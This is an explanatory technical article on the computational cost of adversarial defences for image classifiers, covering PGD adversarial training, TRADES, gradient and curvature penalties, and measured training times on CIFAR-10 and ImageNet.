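# The computational cost of adversarial defences and fair comparison on large image benchmarks

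## What is an adversarial defence, and what does its computational cost consist of?

An adversarial defence is a method for making an image classifier harder to fool. Modern classifiers are neural networks, and someone can make them misclassify an image by deliberately altering it too slightly for a person to notice. The altered image is called an adversarial example. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported this effect in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They found the alterations by searching for the changes that most increased the network's prediction error.

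Defences soon followed, but most failed. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes how researchers broke many published defences with stronger attacks, and it names three classes that have held up. Adversarial training trains the network on attacked images. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most likely answer. Formal verification proves that no change within a set limit can alter the network's answer. All three require extra computation, and none has fully solved the problem. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, still describe robustness to small bounded changes as "largely unsolved".

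### The perturbation budget

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the example that most introductions repeat. They shifted the colour values of an ImageNet photograph by 0.007, some up and some down. GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, then changed its answer from "panda" to "gibbon", as the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) recounts. A shift of 0.007 on GoogLeNet's internal scale equals one step in the whole numbers from 0 to 255 that digital photographs usually use to store each colour value.

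An attacker with no limits could replace the image with a picture of something else, so researchers set a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), which is the largest change the attacker may make. They measure the change, δ, with a norm. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single colour value, so a budget of 4/255 lets the attacker move every value in the image by up to four steps on the 0 to 255 scale. The l2 norm is the geometric length of the change, the square root of the sum of its squares, so the attacker may concentrate the change in a few pixels or spread it thinly over the whole image. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, give a rough conversion for ImageNet: an l2 budget of 3, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1, corresponds to about 2/255 in l-infinity. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values, and moving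 each of them by 2/255 gives an l2 length of about 3.

The large number of values also partly explains why tiny changes work. In a linear unit with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, an attacker who moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by εmn. This shift can be large even when ε is tiny, because n is large. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen to them.

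The directions have to be right, though, and finding them is the first computational cost of a defence. Random noise takes almost no computation to generate, but its effects mostly cancel out. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it as a defence on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. A network with ordinary training got 89.4% of attacked digits wrong. Training with random noise of the same size as the attack left the error at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise, while training on properly computed attacks reduced it to 17.9%. MNIST is a very easy dataset, but the gap is large. To make useful training images, a defender has to compute a gradient for each one to find the harmful direction.

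### Adversarial training and the PGD attack

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem, and most later work uses their formulation. For a training set of N images it comes to this:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\; \max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}}\; L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i)$$

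Here x_i is the i-th image, y_i is its correct label, δ_i is the attacker's change to the image, and θ is the network's weights. L is the loss, which grows as the network's answer gets worse. S is the set of changes that the budget allows, for example every δ whose l-infinity norm is at most ε. The inner maximisation is the attack, which looks for the allowed change that gives the highest loss on one image with the network fixed. The outer minimisation is the training, which looks for weights that make this highest loss, averaged over the N images, as small as possible.

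Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a network of useful size. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which repeats one update, written here for a single image x with label y:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta,\, x^{t},\, y)\right)\right)$$

The image after t steps is x^t. The input gradient, ∇ₓL, shows whether raising each colour value would raise the loss, and how steeply. The function sgn keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, plus one or minus one, and α is the step size. If a step takes the image outside the budget, the projection Π brings it back inside. For the l-infinity norm, this means clipping each colour value to its allowed range. Suppose a colour value starts at 100 on the 0–255 scale, the budget is 4/255 and α is 2/255. Two upward steps take the value to 104. A third would take it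 to 106, and the projection returns it to 104.

PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget, and PGD-K denotes PGD run for K steps. The older fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the special case of one step of size ε from the original image.

The inner problem could have many bad local solutions, so a few steps of PGD might not be enough to find a strong attack. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended in many different places, but their final losses were close together, and individual runs levelled off after a few steps. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence came from MNIST and CIFAR-10, so the conjecture has good support for small images. If nothing like it were true, adversarial training would be impractical, because every training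 image would need an enormous search.

For the outer problem, they did the simplest thing and updated the weights on the attacked image as if it were ordinary data. This method doesn't differentiate through the attack, so unlike some other defences, it needs no second derivatives.

### Forward passes, backward passes and two kinds of gradient

A forward pass evaluates the network once. The first layer takes in an image, each later layer transforms the previous layer's output, and the last produces a score for every class. A backward pass starts from the loss and applies the chain rule through the same layers in reverse to find how a small change in some quantity would affect the loss. It uses the intermediate results of the forward pass, so the computer has to keep them in memory until the backward pass reaches them.

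Ordinary training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, ∇_θL, to change the network. An attack uses the gradient with respect to the pixels, ∇ₓL, to change the image and leaves the network unchanged. According to Shafahi and colleagues, the two gradients take about the same amount of computation, since each requires a complete forward and backward pass. A single backward pass can produce both if they refer to the same image and the same weights. PGD breaks this condition at every step because it must compute each new gradient on the image that the previous step produced. Multi-step adversarial training therefore multiplies the computation of ordinary training by a factor that grows with the number of steps, K, and the K steps for one image must run one after another even when other processors are idle.

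### The datasets, and what robust accuracy measures

Three image collections carry most of the comparisons between defences of unequal cost.

| Dataset | Training images | Images used for testing | Resolution (pixels) | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 32 × 32 | 10 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 100,000 | 10,000 | 64 × 64 | 200 |
| ImageNet-1k | 1,281,167 | 50,000 | varies; commonly cropped to 224 × 224 | 1,000 |

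ImageNet-1k thus has about 26 times as many training images as CIFAR-10, each with 49 times as many pixels. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) note in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that "ImageNet" can also mean the full collection of 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories. In papers on defences it nearly always means ImageNet-1k. ImageNet-1k also has 100,000 official test images, but the organisers never released their labels, so researchers report results on the 50,000 validation images. Mucsányi and colleagues consider this less trustworthy, and reasonably so, since researchers can then tune a method on the same images they use to evaluate it.

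Researchers compare defences by their robust accuracy, which *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard for defences, defines as the fraction of images that a classifier labels correctly under every allowed perturbation. Its l-infinity budgets are 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, and its l2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5. Researchers chose these values so that no allowed change should alter an image's true label. Staying correct within such a budget is necessary but not sufficient for robustness in a broader sense, because a real attacker may rotate the image or put a sticker on the object.

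Computing a network's exact accuracy against every allowed perturbation is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, and infeasible for large ones. An attack can only show that some images fail. Some of the images that survive it would fail under a better attack, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true one. In practice, robust accuracy is therefore the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and a stated budget, and the figure is hard to interpret without both. On CIFAR-10, Shafahi and colleagues found that a network with ordinary training classified 95.01% of clean test images correctly and none under a 20-step PGD attack. A network trained against 7-step PGD classified 87.25% correctly on clean images, 45.84% under the same 20-step attack, and 45.29% under a 100-step attack.

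### Four ways to measure cost

FLOPs are the floating-point operations, mostly multiplications and additions, that a computation requires. The count has the advantage of not depending on the machine, but some researchers count a multiplication and the addition after it as one operation and others as two. Wall-clock time is the time a job takes from start to end on particular hardware. GPU-hours are that time in hours multiplied by the number of graphics processors used, so eight GPUs running for a day use 192 GPU-hours. Multiplying GPU-hours by an hourly rental price gives the cost in money. Peak memory is the most memory a job occupies at any moment. Unlike the other measures, it sets a hard limit, because a job that needs more memory than the chip has cannot run until someone shrinks the batch of images or the network.

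These measures can rank two methods differently. In *The Efficiency Misnomer*, Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021) trained a family of image classifiers that differed only in shape. A deep network with 48 layers and a wide one with 12 needed practically the same arithmetic per image, 4.43 and 4.44 billion FLOPs. But the deep network took 0.64 milliseconds per image and the wide one 0.35, because layers have to run one after another, while the arithmetic within a wide layer can run in parallel. At equal FLOPs, the deep network was more accurate on ImageNet, with 61.8% against 58.3%. At roughly equal time, a still wider network was more accurate than the deep one, reaching 63.3% in 0.68 milliseconds, although it did three quarters more arithmetic. *The Framework Tax* (2023) similarly warns that FLOPs are often a poor guide to the real running time of language models.

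The same disagreements occur among defences. The steps of PGD must run one after another, like the layers of a deep network, whereas the noisy copies in randomized smoothing can go through the network in parallel. This difference matters little on a chip that a large batch already keeps fully busy, but it matters more when someone wants to finish sooner by adding chips. Memory use and running time can also diverge. PGD can discard its intermediate results after each step, so more steps lengthen training without raising peak memory much. A defence that differentiates through a gradient computation must also keep that computation's intermediate results, and it may run out of memory long before it runs out of time.

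GPU-hours are an imperfect measure of computation because an old GPU does less computation in an hour than a new one. Epochs, meaning complete runs through the training set, are a worse measure because an epoch of adversarial training includes all the attack steps, which ordinary training doesn't have.

### Three separate bills

Training is the part of the computation that most papers report. The defender does it once for each finished network, but usually several times in research, because each new setting of the method requires another training run.

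Test-time computation is repeated for every image the network classifies. Adversarial training adds none directly, because the finished network needs one forward pass per image, like any other network of its size. It may have to be a bigger network, though, as Mądry and colleagues found that resisting strong attacks takes considerably more capacity than classifying clean images. Randomized smoothing does most of its computation at test time, as do defences that run a small optimisation on each incoming image to clean it up. Dehghani and colleagues cite estimates from NVIDIA and Amazon that 80 to 90% of machine learning work consists of running finished models. Test-time computation may therefore be the deciding factor for a commercial service, but it matters little for a paper that classifies 50,000 validation images once.

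Anyone who wants to know whether the defence works also needs compute to attack it. A common standard is AutoAttack, the fixed set of four attacks from *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). Using too little compute for the attack makes the defence look better, because a weak attack leaves more images correctly classified.

It also depends on how much computation the defence does at test time. A gradient-based attack has to run the whole defence at every step. If a defence averages over 100 noisy copies of an image, a 100-step attack on that image takes 10,000 forward and backward passes, compared with 100 for an undefended network. Over the whole ImageNet validation set, that comes to 500 million. Croce and colleagues exclude classifiers with an optimisation loop at test time from their leaderboard, partly because computing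 gradients through the loop is very difficult or takes an enormous amount of computation. They also exclude classifiers with random components, because randomness makes the standard attacks much less effective. They intend to lift both restrictions if someone finds a reliable standard way to test such defences.

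## How much extra computation does multi-step adversarial training need?

In published timings on small images, training with seven PGD steps took 5.3 to 6.9 times as long as ordinary training of the same network. Ten steps took 6.2 to 6.7 times as long in another group's runs. Most of the increase comes from the extra passes through the network that PGD requires.

### Counting the passes

Nearly all the arithmetic in a network consists of multiplications by weights. Take a layer with 1,000 inputs, h, and 500 outputs, so that its weight matrix W has 500,000 entries. The forward pass computes Wh, which takes one multiplication per weight. In the backward pass the layer receives g, the gradient of the loss with respect to its outputs, and from it the computer can work out two things:

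$$\nabla_h L = W^{\top} g \qquad\qquad \nabla_W L = g\,h^{\top}$$

Backpropagation passes the gradient with respect to h to the layer below, and training uses the gradient with respect to W to update the weights. Computing each gradient takes another 500,000 multiplications, so a full backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. An attack uses only the gradient with respect to the pixels, so it can skip every weight gradient, and its backward pass takes about as much computation as a forward pass. Convolutional layers reuse each weight at many positions in the image, which multiplies the counts for the forward pass and both gradients by the same factor.

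Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in computing for AI, found that in deep convolutional networks with large batches, the backward pass almost always takes close to twice as much computation as the forward pass. In other settings, the ratio can be anywhere from one to three. The lowest layer's backward pass takes relatively less computation because ordinary training doesn't use the gradient with respect to the pixels, but one layer among dozens hardly changes the total.

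Ordinary training thus costs 1 + 2 = 3 for each image. A PGD step costs 1 + 1 = 2, and after K such steps the network still has to learn from the attacked image, which costs 3 as before. The total is 2K + 3, and the ratio to ordinary training is

$$\frac{2K+3}{3} = 1 + \frac{2K}{3}$$

so each attack step adds two thirds of an ordinary training iteration.

| PGD steps, K | Cost in forward passes, 2K+3 | Ratio to ordinary training | Ratio by the K+1 count |
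|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.7 | 2 |
| 3 | 9 | 3.0 | 4 |
| 7 | 17 | 5.7 | 8 |
| 10 | 23 | 7.7 | 11 |

The last column gives the figure papers usually quote. Shafahi and colleagues, for example, put the computation at roughly K + 1 times that of ordinary training, because they count both kinds of gradient as taking equal computation. The ratio is also K + 1 if the program computes the weight gradients during the attack and then discards them. Each attack step then takes 3 units of computation instead of 2, so the total is 3K + 3, compared with 3 for ordinary training. At ten steps, this wasted work increases the computation for the whole run by 43%, and a programmer can avoid it by requesting only the input gradient.

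Shafahi and colleagues also say that adversarial training takes 3 to 30 times as long as standard training. By the 2K+3 count, a threefold slowdown corresponds to three steps and a thirtyfold slowdown to about 43. Researchers don't normally use that many steps on CIFAR-10, but 40 is common on MNIST, where the networks are tiny.

### The 27 passes of TRADES

Many recent defences use a more expensive loss than plain adversarial training. Plain adversarial training shows the network only attacked images, and accuracy on clean images suffers. Hongyang Zhang and colleagues proposed TRADES in 2019 to balance the two. Write f(x) for the network's output on the clean image x, and f(x + δ) for its output on the attacked one. The TRADES loss is then

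$$L\big(f(x),\,y\big) + \beta\, D\big(f(x+\delta),\,f(x)\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. D measures how far apart the two outputs are, and a larger β gives more weight to keeping them close. The attack also changes, and now searches for the δ that moves the output furthest from the clean output, whatever the correct label is.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured this method with a FLOP counter. With ten attack steps, one training iteration needed 27 times the FLOPs of a forward pass. They account for the 27 as follows:

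| Part of one training iteration | Cost in forward passes | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Ten attack steps, each with a forward pass and an input-only backward pass | 20 | 20 |
| One forward pass on the clean image, to give the attack its point of comparison | 1 | 21 |
| Two forward passes for the loss, on the clean and the attacked image | 2 | 23 |
| One backward pass through both images, with weight gradients | 4 | 27 |

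Ordinary training takes the equivalent of 3 forward passes per iteration, so the adversarial iteration needs nine times as much computation. The backward pass counts as 4 forward passes because the loss depends on two outputs, which in effect doubles the batch. Bartoldson and colleagues point out that reusing the clean output from the attack would save one forward pass and lower the ratio to about 8.7.

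TRADES with K steps takes 2K + 7 passes, four more than plain PGD training. The extra passes add 17% to the computation at ten steps and 80% at one step. The figure of nine times the computation of standard training therefore applies to TRADES with ten steps, and the figure for plain PGD training with the same attack is 7.7.

### Checking the count against measured times

Three groups timed ordinary and PGD training on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, which has the same number and size of images but 100 classes. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, trained a ResNeXt-34 network on a single consumer GPU. Gupta, Dube and Verma, in *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs*, used two V100 data-centre GPUs and trained every network for 155 epochs. Shafahi and colleagues trained a WideResNet, a network with unusually wide layers.

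| Timings by | Dataset and network | K | Ordinary (hours) | PGD (hours) | Measured ratio | (2K+3)/3 | K+1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finlay and Oberman | CIFAR-10, ResNeXt-34, ε = 2/255 | 7 | 2.06 | 10.82 | 5.3 | 5.7 | 8 |
| Finlay and Oberman | CIFAR-10, ResNeXt-34, ε = 8/255 | 7 | 2.06 | 12.10 | 5.9 | 5.7 | 8 |
| Gupta and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 10 | 1.1 | 6.8 | 6.2 | 7.7 | 11 |
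| Gupta and colleagues | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28x10 | 10 | 2.2 | 14.7 | 6.7 | 7.7 | 11 |
| Shafahi and colleagues | CIFAR-10, WideResNet 32-10 | 7 | 13.0 | 90.3 | 6.9 | 5.7 | 8 |
| Shafahi and colleagues | CIFAR-100, WideResNet 32-10 | 2 | 13.5 | 34.2 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 3 |
| Shafahi and colleagues | CIFAR-100, WideResNet 32-10 | 7 | 13.5 | 86.0 | 6.4 | 5.7 | 8 |

The K+1 count is too high in all seven rows. The 2K+3 count is always within 25% of the measured ratio, sometimes above it and sometimes below. Part of the scatter is probably noise. One of Finlay and Oberman's two runs took 12% longer than the other, although they differ only in the perturbation budget, which doesn't affect how much arithmetic the attack needs.

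The ten-step runs by Gupta and colleagues were faster than the count implies, and rounding in the published hours isn't enough to explain the difference. A likely reason is the work done once per iteration with or without an attack: loading and cropping the images, applying the weight update, and exchanging weight gradients between the two GPUs. This fixed work takes up a larger share of an ordinary iteration than of an adversarial one, so it lowers the ratio of adversarial to ordinary training time. To explain the whole difference, it would have to take as long as 0.9 of a forward pass for the ResNet-50 and 0.5 for the slower WideResNet. Those amounts are plausible, but they are inferred from the totals.

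Shafahi and colleagues' runs showed the opposite. Their three CIFAR-100 timings, including the one without any attack, fall on a straight line: 811 minutes plus 621 for each PGD step. One step therefore took 0.77 of an ordinary iteration, compared with 0.67 by the 2K+3 count and 1 by the K+1 count. It may have exceeded the 2K+3 figure because the program did some unnecessary work on weight gradients, or because input gradients ran more slowly than forward passes with the same arithmetic. The total times aren't enough to tell which. Epoch AI measured GPU utilisation between 0.3 and 0.75 of the theoretical maximum for most network designs. If attack steps and weight updates differ in utilisation, the ratio of hours will differ from the ratio of FLOPs.

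The best test of how cost depends on K comes from Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*. They trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 with four different numbers of steps, on one GPU:

| PGD steps, K | Training time (minutes) | Accuracy on clean images | Robust accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 435 | 93.18% | 22.3% |
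| 3 | 785 | 89.95% | 41.38% |
| 5 | 1,140 | 85.24% | 43.55% |
| 10 | 2,027 | 87.49% | 47.07% |

To within a few minutes, the times fit a line with 257 minutes of fixed time plus 177 minutes per step. By the 2K+3 count, the fixed part should equal 1.5 steps, and here it equals 1.45. The true agreement may be slightly less close. Zheng and colleagues also timed the two parts of the ten-step run separately, and the attack took 1,813 minutes while the weight updates took 214, equal to only 1.2 steps. Some of the fixed time evidently belongs to the attack, for instance to setting it up. Either way, the attack takes up about nine tenths of a ten-step run.

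The last column helps in deciding how many steps to use. Going from one step to three added 19 points of robust accuracy and took 80% more time. Going from three to ten added under 6 points and multiplied the time by 2.6. Other low-compute methods that train with a single step do much better than the 22.3% here, but have other problems. Shafahi and colleagues found a similar gain on CIFAR-100, where using seven steps instead of two raised robust accuracy from 17.08% to 22.76% and took two and a half times as long. Both groups measured robustness with 20-step PGD, and a stronger attack would lower all these accuracies.

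Zheng and colleagues also timed TRADES, which took 36% longer than plain adversarial training at one step, 10% longer at three, and almost exactly the same time at ten. The extra time shrinks as K grows, as expected, but the count gives larger increases of 80%, 44% and 17%. They ran each method in its original code, so a faster TRADES implementation could have offset part of the extra computation.

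### Waiting time and memory

The K attack steps on an image must run in order because each starts from the previous step's result. The weight update can start only after all K steps finish, and the attack on the next batch can start only after that update because each attack must target the current network.

Adding GPUs doesn't remove this wait. Each batch is usually divided among the GPUs, so every GPU attacks fewer images but still goes through all K steps. With unlimited processors, only the order of operations would limit the speed. An ordinary update would then take one forward and one backward sweep through the layers, because spare processors could compute each layer's weight gradient while the backward sweep continued. PGD training would take K + 1 sweeps in each direction, so it would be K + 1 times slower, or 11 times at ten steps, even if the program skipped the weight gradients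 that the attack doesn't need. The ratio of 7.7 applies to fully busy hardware, and the relative delay grows as a laboratory spreads the same batch over more machines.

Peak memory hardly rises with K, since PGD discards its intermediate results after each step. An attack step can even need less memory than a weight update. The weight gradient depends on the layer's input h, so the program has to keep h from the forward pass. The gradient passed back towards the pixels depends only on W and g, so the program needs to keep little beyond what the nonlinear parts of the network require.

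*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compares over twenty adversarial training methods in shared code. Multi-step PGD training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 took 7,027 seconds, 3.5 times as long as the 1,996 seconds for single-step training. Both runs peaked at 1.39 GB of memory. They used weight averaging, which also stores a running average of the weights. Without it, PGD training peaked at 1.30 GB.

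TRADES should need more memory than training on the attacked image alone, because its backward pass goes through the clean and attacked images together and the program must store the intermediate results for both. With a large network, this could force a smaller batch.

### More epochs and more images

The 2K+3 count applies to one image in one epoch. In *Efficient Adversarial Training with Data Pruning*, Kaufmann, Zhao and colleagues (2022) describe the running time of a whole run as the number of passes per image multiplied by the number of images and the number of epochs. When they discarded half of CIFAR-10 early in a training run, the time fell from about 30 minutes to 18. This supports the claim that running time is proportional to the number of images, given that the first epochs used the full set.

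Needing more epochs or more images multiplies the slowdown from the attack, so some published slowdowns exceed any count of passes. Zheng and colleagues report that adversarial training can take close to 100 times as long as ordinary training to converge. In their MNIST example, with 40 attack steps, it took 3,933 seconds against 39.7. The 2K+3 count gives a factor of only 28, and even K+1 gives only 41. But the weight updates alone took 210 seconds in the adversarial run, over five times as long as the whole of ordinary training. An update takes the same arithmetic on an attacked image as on a clean one, so the adversarial run must have made more updates or made them less efficiently. Similarly, in their CIFAR-10 comparison, adversarial training took 2,027 minutes against 55, with 214 minutes for the updates. Neither ratio is a fair estimate of how much computation the attack alone adds.

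Extra training images increase computation far more. The strongest CIFAR-10 defences add synthetic images from generative models to the 50,000 real ones. Bartoldson and colleagues studied how robustness improves with scale by training networks on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, equivalent to 100 to 2,000 epochs of the original dataset. Their best network processed 500 million images during training, equivalent to 10,000 epochs, which took more than 10²¹ FLOPs.

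At 27 forward passes per image, that run takes 13.5 billion forward passes. This is roughly 580 times the 23 million or so needed for an ordinary 155-epoch run like those of Gupta and colleagues, before allowing for any difference in network size. The ten-step attack and the TRADES loss multiply the computation by 9, and the additional images multiply it by a further 65.

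## What do defences with second-order terms cost, and can the terms be approximated?

Adversarial training runs an attack on every training image. Other defences run a short attack or none, and add a term to the loss that penalises large or erratic changes in the network's output when its input changes slightly. These penalties usually contain input gradients, so computing the weight update requires differentiating a derivative. In published timings, training with a penalty and no attack took 1.6 to about 4 times as long as ordinary training. That is less time than seven-step PGD training takes, but these methods can use a lot of memory or provide weaker robustness.

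### The input-gradient penalty

The oldest of these penalties is the squared size of the input gradient:

$$L(\theta,x,y)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\big\|\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big\|^2$$

The number λ sets how much the penalty counts. Finlay and Oberman recount that Drucker and LeCun introduced the penalty in 1991 to help networks generalise to new data, and that Ross and Doshi-Velez proposed it as an adversarial defence in 2018.

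Gradient penalties are based on a linear approximation of the loss. For a small change δ, the loss moves from L(x) to about L(x) + δ·∇ₓL. An attacker with an l-infinity budget ε can follow the signs of the gradient and raise the loss by about ε times the gradient's l1 norm, which is the sum of its absolute entries. A defender against l-infinity attacks therefore penalises the l1 norm, and a defender against l2 attacks penalises the l2 norm. If the loss were exactly linear within the budget, the penalty could replace the inner maximisation of adversarial training without any search.

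Real losses are curved, so a network can learn a loss that is flat at the training image and steep a short distance away. A gradient-based attack then gets no useful direction, and the network looks robust although adversarial examples still exist. Researchers call this gradient obfuscation, and several early defences built on small gradients failed because of it. Anyone proposing a penalty on gradient size now has to test it with attacks that don't rely on the gradient at the image.

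### Double backpropagation

To train on the penalty, a program needs its derivative with respect to the weights. Writing g for the input gradient, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta\,\tfrac12\|g\|^2=\left(\frac{\partial g}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} g,\qquad g=\nabla_x L$$

Each entry of the matrix ∂g/∂θ is a mixed second derivative of the loss, which measures how fast the gradient at one pixel changes as one weight changes. For a network with one weight w, one input x and the loss ½(wx − y)², the input gradient is g = w(wx − y). With w = 2, x = 1 and y = 1, g is 2. Raising w raises g at a rate of 2wx − y = 3, so the penalty ½g² rises at a rate of 2 × 3 = 6.

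A ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, so for one ImageNet image the matrix would have nearly 4 trillion entries. No program builds it, because the update uses only its product with g. The program first computes g and records every operation of that backward pass, as it normally does for the forward pass. It then runs a second backward pass through the whole record. This method, called double backpropagation, gives the exact derivative up to rounding error.

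The penalty doubles the arithmetic of ordinary training. If a forward pass counts as 1 unit, the forward pass and the input-only backward pass take 2 units together. The second backward pass goes through both of them, and for each multiplication by a weight it requires two more, one to carry the derivative onwards and one to collect the weight gradient. This adds 4 units, for a total of 6, compared with 3 for ordinary training, 5 for one-step PGD training and 7 for two-step PGD training.

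Memory is a bigger concern. Unlike PGD, double backpropagation has to keep the intermediate results of the forward pass and the first backward pass until the second backward pass has used them. In a deep network, this can nearly double peak memory and force a smaller batch.

### Why the full input Hessian is out of reach

A small gradient protects an image only as far as the loss stays close to linear, so some defences also penalise curvature. The input Hessian, H, is the table of second derivatives of the loss with respect to every pair of colour values. Its eigenvalues measure how sharply the loss bends along its eigenvectors.

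Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, worked out what bending does to robustness when a quadratic curve describes the loss well. Let c be the rise in loss that would flip the network's answer, ‖g‖ the l2 length of the input gradient, and ν the largest eigenvalue of H. The smallest change that fools the network then has an l2 length of at least

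$$\frac{\|g\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|^2}}-1\right)$$

When c and ‖g‖ are both 1, this guaranteed distance approaches 1 as the curvature approaches 0. It is 0.5 when ν is 4 and 0.33 when ν is 12, although the gradient at the image is the same in all three cases.

Penalising the Hessian H directly is impractical for large images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so its Hessian has 3,072² entries, about 9.4 million, which take up 38 MB as 32-bit numbers. An ImageNet image has 150,528 values, 49 times as many, so its Hessian has 49² = 2,401 times as many entries. These 22.7 billion entries take up about 91 GB. Because the Hessian is symmetric, a program could store only half of them, but a batch of 32 images would still need well over a terabyte. Computing the Hessian one column at a time would take 150,528 separate computations per image, or about 193 billion for one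 pass through the training set. Training with the penalty would also require third derivatives.

What is affordable is a Hessian-vector product, Hz, which describes how the gradient changes as the image moves in one chosen direction z. A program can get it without ever forming H, either exactly by double backpropagation or approximately with a finite difference:

$$Hz\approx\frac{\nabla_x L(x+hz)-\nabla_x L(x)}{h}$$

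The function a² + 3ab has gradient (2a + 3b, 3a), which equals (5, 3) when a and b are both 1. Increasing a to 1.1 changes the gradient to (5.2, 3.3). Dividing the difference by 0.1 gives (2, 3), the first column of the Hessian. With 150,528 inputs, two gradients are still enough to estimate Hz, the Hessian times a direction z, and Hz takes up only as much memory as an image.

### CURE and the change in the gradient

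Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built a defence on this product and called it CURE, for curvature regularisation. They could have estimated the sum of all squared eigenvalues by averaging ‖Hz‖² over many random directions, but every direction requires another gradient. They measured the eigenvalues of CIFAR-10 networks and found that only a few were large. The input gradient also pointed roughly along the most curved direction. The alignment between the two, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.43 in an ordinary network and 0.90 after fine-tuning on attacked images, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. CURE therefore uses one direction per image, the normalised sign of the gradient, and penalises

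$$\big\|\nabla_x L(x+hz)-\nabla_x L(x)\big\|^2,\qquad z=\frac{\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(x))}{\|\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(x))\|}$$

The finite difference removes the Hessian from the penalty, but the penalty still consists of input gradients, so the weight update still needs double backpropagation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues count two backward passes, compared with around ten for a strong attack, but those two passes only compute the penalty. With the weight update included, the two gradients take 2 units of compute each and the second backward pass through both takes 8, for a total of 12. That is four times ordinary training and about half the 23 units needed for ten-step PGD training.

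One measurement is close to this count. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) trained a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Explicitly penalising curvature took about four times as long as their own method, which adds almost no time to ordinary training. Their method only raises the learning rate, which tends to steer training towards less curved solutions. They used a different curvature penalty from CURE, so the agreement may be partly luck. Their results also don't establish a faster substitute for CURE, because they studied whether explanations of a network's decisions stay stable under attack, and a stable explanation doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

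CURE saves further time by starting from a network that has already had ordinary training and fine-tuning it for 20 epochs. The results on CIFAR-10, under 20-step PGD with a budget of 8/255, were:

| Network | Accuracy on | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | clean images | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18 | attacked images | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
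| WideResNet-28x10 | clean images | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet-28x10 | attacked images | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

CURE gave up 7.4 points of robust accuracy on the smaller network and 4.4 on the larger one. The robustness it provided seems genuine. Increasing the attack steps from 20 to 100 lowered the WideResNet's robust accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.1%, and an attack that uses no gradients was weaker than PGD, leaving 44.5% of images correctly classified.

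### Differencing the loss itself

Finlay and Oberman went a step further and took the finite difference of the loss, so that no gradient remains in the penalty. The slope of the loss along the gradient's own direction equals the gradient's length. They compute the input gradient once, scale it to a direction d of length 1, and use

$$\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_2^2\approx\left(\frac{L(x+hd)-L(x)}{h}\right)^2$$

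with h = 0.01. The important step is to treat d as a fixed list of numbers, with no record of how the program computed it. The weight update then needs only an ordinary backward pass through two loss values, one for the image and one for its slightly shifted copy. For l-infinity attacks, they replace d with the scaled sign of the gradient, which approximates the l1 penalty.

Finite differences don't reduce the arithmetic. The forward pass, the input gradient and the forward pass on the shifted copy take 3 units of computation, and the backward pass through both images takes 4. The total of 7 is one more than for double backpropagation. Yet Finlay and Oberman found finite differences about 10% faster on networks sized for MNIST and about 50% faster on CIFAR-10 networks, probably because software libraries run ordinary forward and backward passes very efficiently but have less well tuned routines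 for differentiating a backward pass.

On CIFAR-10, training took 5.2 hours, about two and a half times as long as ordinary training and less than half as long as seven-step adversarial training. The stronger setting, λ = 1, left 58.7% of images misclassified at 8/255. The network adversarially trained at 8/255 misclassified 46.0%, nearly 13 points fewer. Finlay and Oberman describe adversarial training as about 5 points better, which is correct for the network they trained with the smaller budget of 2/255.

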